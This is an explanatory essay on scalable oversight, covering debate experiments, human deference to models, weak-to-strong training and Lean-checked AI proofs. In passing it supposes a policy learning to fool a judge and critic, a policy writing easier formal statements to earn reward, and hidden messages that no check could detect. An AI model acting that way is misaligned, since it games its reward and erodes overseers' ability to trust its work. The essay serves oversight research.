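Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to judge AI systems that know more than they do. Each AI debater tries to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find every mistake alone.

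In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine sets of two-choice questions, including mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. Copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, a strong model at the time, argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones. For comparison, judges also answered the questions directly, or questioned a single "consultant" that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

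Judges did better with debate than with a consultant on every kind of task, but the results were much less favourable to debate when compared with judges answering directly. On reading tasks, where only the debaters could read the article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. On text questions where the judge and debaters had the same information, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B less accurate. It also made Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate, but that judge was no weaker than the debaters.

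In a variant closer to real training, the consultant argued for the answer it considered correct. Judges believed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right, so training on their verdicts could reinforce its errors. When the consultant faced an opponent, judges became much better at rejecting its wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting its right ones. Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate.

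*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps. In its version of debate, a strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem and argues for it. A critic then agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The table compares this with having the proposer argue alone, and shows the gains in macro-F1, an accuracy score out of 100 that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight.

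| Stronger model | Judge | Problems solved alone (stronger model, judge) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 73.7%, 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | gpt-oss, 20 billion | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4, not significant |
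| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2, not significant |

The two pairs with the widest capability gaps gained about as much from debate as any other pair. They worked on logic puzzles while the others wrote code, so the task may partly explain their gains.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two critic-judge pairs that gained nothing, the critic was about as good as the judge or slightly worse. Those judges also largely stopped checking solutions themselves. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had checked the solution 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. Because the study covered only five pairs, these conditions are a plausible hypothesis.

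Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as they did without it. Accepting bad solutions is the more harmful error in training, but Elasky and colleagues did not train a policy on these verdicts, so they did not test whether one could learn to fool the judge and critic together.

### Do people defer to the system they are judging?

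Human judges who know that a system is usually right may trust it too much. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question a language model whose answers were right three times out of four, and they knew that it was usually but not always right.

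Participants answered 55% of the questions correctly on their own and 71% after talking to the model. Always accepting the model's answers would have given them 75%. Half of the participants also read arguments for both answers before the conversation. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they were less likely to follow the model and did better on the questions it got wrong.

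A second study gave judges far more time. Each of 106 people answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which the model had written to help people check its answer. Those with the list averaged 73% correct, and those without it averaged 74%. The model alone was again right 75% of the time, so about 16 hours of research per person produced no gain over accepting all of the model's answers. Research also made participants more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones.

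Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more optimistic 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the original gain may have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This strategy would help less as models come to know nearly everything their judges know.

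### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

A weak supervisor may not need to judge accurately if the stronger model already understands the task. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI in three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on those imperfect labels.
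3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to measure the best performance they could expect from it.

Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

For example, if the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels scores 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

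The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 supervised by a model at about GPT-2's level typically recovered around half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the gap was small and almost nothing when the supervisor was very weak. When predicting which of two answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This is the least encouraging result and the most relevant to RLHF, because reward models make the same kind of prediction.

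When a student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, because it was learning the supervisor's errors. This resembles over-optimisation of a reward model. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, reduced the problem on language tasks. For the largest student with the smallest supervisor, it raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

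Burns and colleagues also tried training models in stages, with each model labelling data for the next larger one. This helped considerably in chess, where large gaps between the weak and strong models had been the main problem, but only a little on language tasks and not at all with human preferences.

These experiments favor the weak supervisor in two ways. The student's pretraining text contained many human-level answers, but a superhuman system's pretraining text might contain no examples of its best abilities. The student also learned to copy a fixed set of labels, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning searches for outputs that the supervisor overrates. Later work has kept the basic design, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same three steps and the same measure.

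### A proof that almost nobody needed to read

The clearest counterexample to the idea that overseers must be larger than the systems they evaluate comes from mathematics. A polytope is a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions, and its diameter is the number of edges on the shortest route between its two most distant corners. In 1957, Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter never exceeds n − d, the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube has 6 faces and 3 dimensions, so the limit is 3, which is also its diameter. The conjecture matters for the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems, because the textbook version moves from corner to corner along a polytope's edges.

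Francisco Santos disproved the original Hirsch conjecture in 2010 with a shape whose diameter was about 5% over the limit. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allows the limit to be any fixed polynomial in n and d, remained open. Kalai ran an online collaboration in 2010 that failed to settle it, as he recounts in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026). On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a disproof by one of its internal models. The disproof is 57 pages long, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*.

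In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts, who works on the simplex method, accepted the result within days without looking at the proof. Huiberts explained, "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim."

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In Lean, a proof is an object that belongs to the statement it proves, much as 7 belongs to the whole numbers. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. If h is such a function and p is a proof of P, then h(p) is a proof of Q. A small program called the kernel accepts h(p) only after checking that h takes proofs of P and that p is one. Long proofs combine many such steps with rules for definitions and induction, and the kernel checks every step mechanically.

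The kernel examines only the finished proof. Faisal reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time the disproof took or how much people guided the model, but neither affects whether the proof is valid. The kernel has no trained parameters and never searches for proofs, but it can reliably check the work of a system that solved a problem mathematicians could not, because correctness here depends on rules that a small program can apply.

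The kernel can also check claims about objects too large to examine directly. Huiberts reports, citing an AI system, that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. No computer could list its corners and measure the distances between them. *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture* (Allamigeon, Canu and Strub, 2023) did check Santos's much smaller example that way, using another proof assistant, Coq, to compute the edges and the diameter.

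Even where direct computation is possible, checking an answer can take less work than producing it. In *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration* (Strub, 2026), an ordinary program lists a shape's corners and a formally verified checker confirms that the list is complete. The checker mostly tests whether given points lie in the shape, and it is typically 1.5 to more than 5 times faster than a leading program that finds the corners. This saving is modest, but a larger benefit is that the program producing the list can contain errors without putting the result at risk.

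### What a proof checker cannot check

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. Suppose someone had written the conjecture so that the limit on the diameter could depend only on the number of dimensions, d, and not on the number of faces. A polygon has only 2 dimensions, but its diameter grows without bound as sides are added, reaching 500 at 1,000 sides. The misstated conjecture is therefore trivially false, and Lean would accept a correct disproof even though it wouldn't settle the intended conjecture.

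Some mistakes of this kind are harder to notice. Lean's natural numbers can't be negative, so 3 − 5 is 0 and 3 − 5 + 5 is 5 rather than 3. A formula that looks right on paper can therefore mean something else in Lean. Reviewers also have to check the definitions and any unproved assumptions the proof relies on. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, but the developer shouldn't leave it to the system under evaluation, because a policy that writes its own statements and earns reward for accepted proofs could learn to write easier ones.

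A correct theorem can also matter less than it appears to. Huiberts points out that practical versions of the simplex method don't follow edges exactly and use many tricks that the theorem ignores. One of these tricks, slightly altering the problem's constraints, allows the method to run in polynomial time. The disproof is valid, but it doesn't show that existing software is slow. People still have to work out what a result means, and Kalai reports that the mathematician Jesús De Loera is planning an online seminar to study this one.

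Many results have no formal proof. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 188 papers by an OpenAI model as of early October and marks the groups of results that include a Lean proof. It repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the results without one could have problems. Most other work an AI system might do has no formal statement to prove.

### Which advantages can replace size?

Making answers easier to check is the best substitute for a larger overseer, because a reliable check works however capable the other system is. Several imperfect checks can also be combined. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that a person accept a model's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often it passes a false claim. If that limit is one half, a false claim has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten checks. The limit has to hold whatever happened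 earlier in the conversation, since the model's answers can influence which questions come next. The checks must also be able to detect the error, and there may be no practical check for a hidden message or the output of a secure pseudorandom generator.

More information can help a weak judge more than any discussion. In the reading tasks of Kenton and colleagues, every judge, including Gemma 7B, was most accurate when it could read the article. Debate recovered only part of that benefit for the judges it helped. A developer who can give the evaluator the policy's sources, test results or activity logs should probably do so before paying for a larger evaluator.

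An opposing expert helps in fewer cases, because it must recognise errors that the judge misses and the judge must be able to verify its objections. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic on the programming problems with a second model that proposed and defended its own solution, the pair that had gained from debate still did worse than with debate. Training can also make a stronger system's work easier to check, as prover-verifier games did for school mathematics, though with some loss of accuracy.

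Giving the judge extra time has the weakest support. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round of argument and three, and Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave the judge nearly all the benefit of a full debate. In Recchia and colleagues' study, participants had 20 minutes and internet access, but most could not tell which legal or medical claims were wrong. More time is likely to help a judge who has a reliable way to check claims but too little time to use it, such as a programmer who could run further tests.
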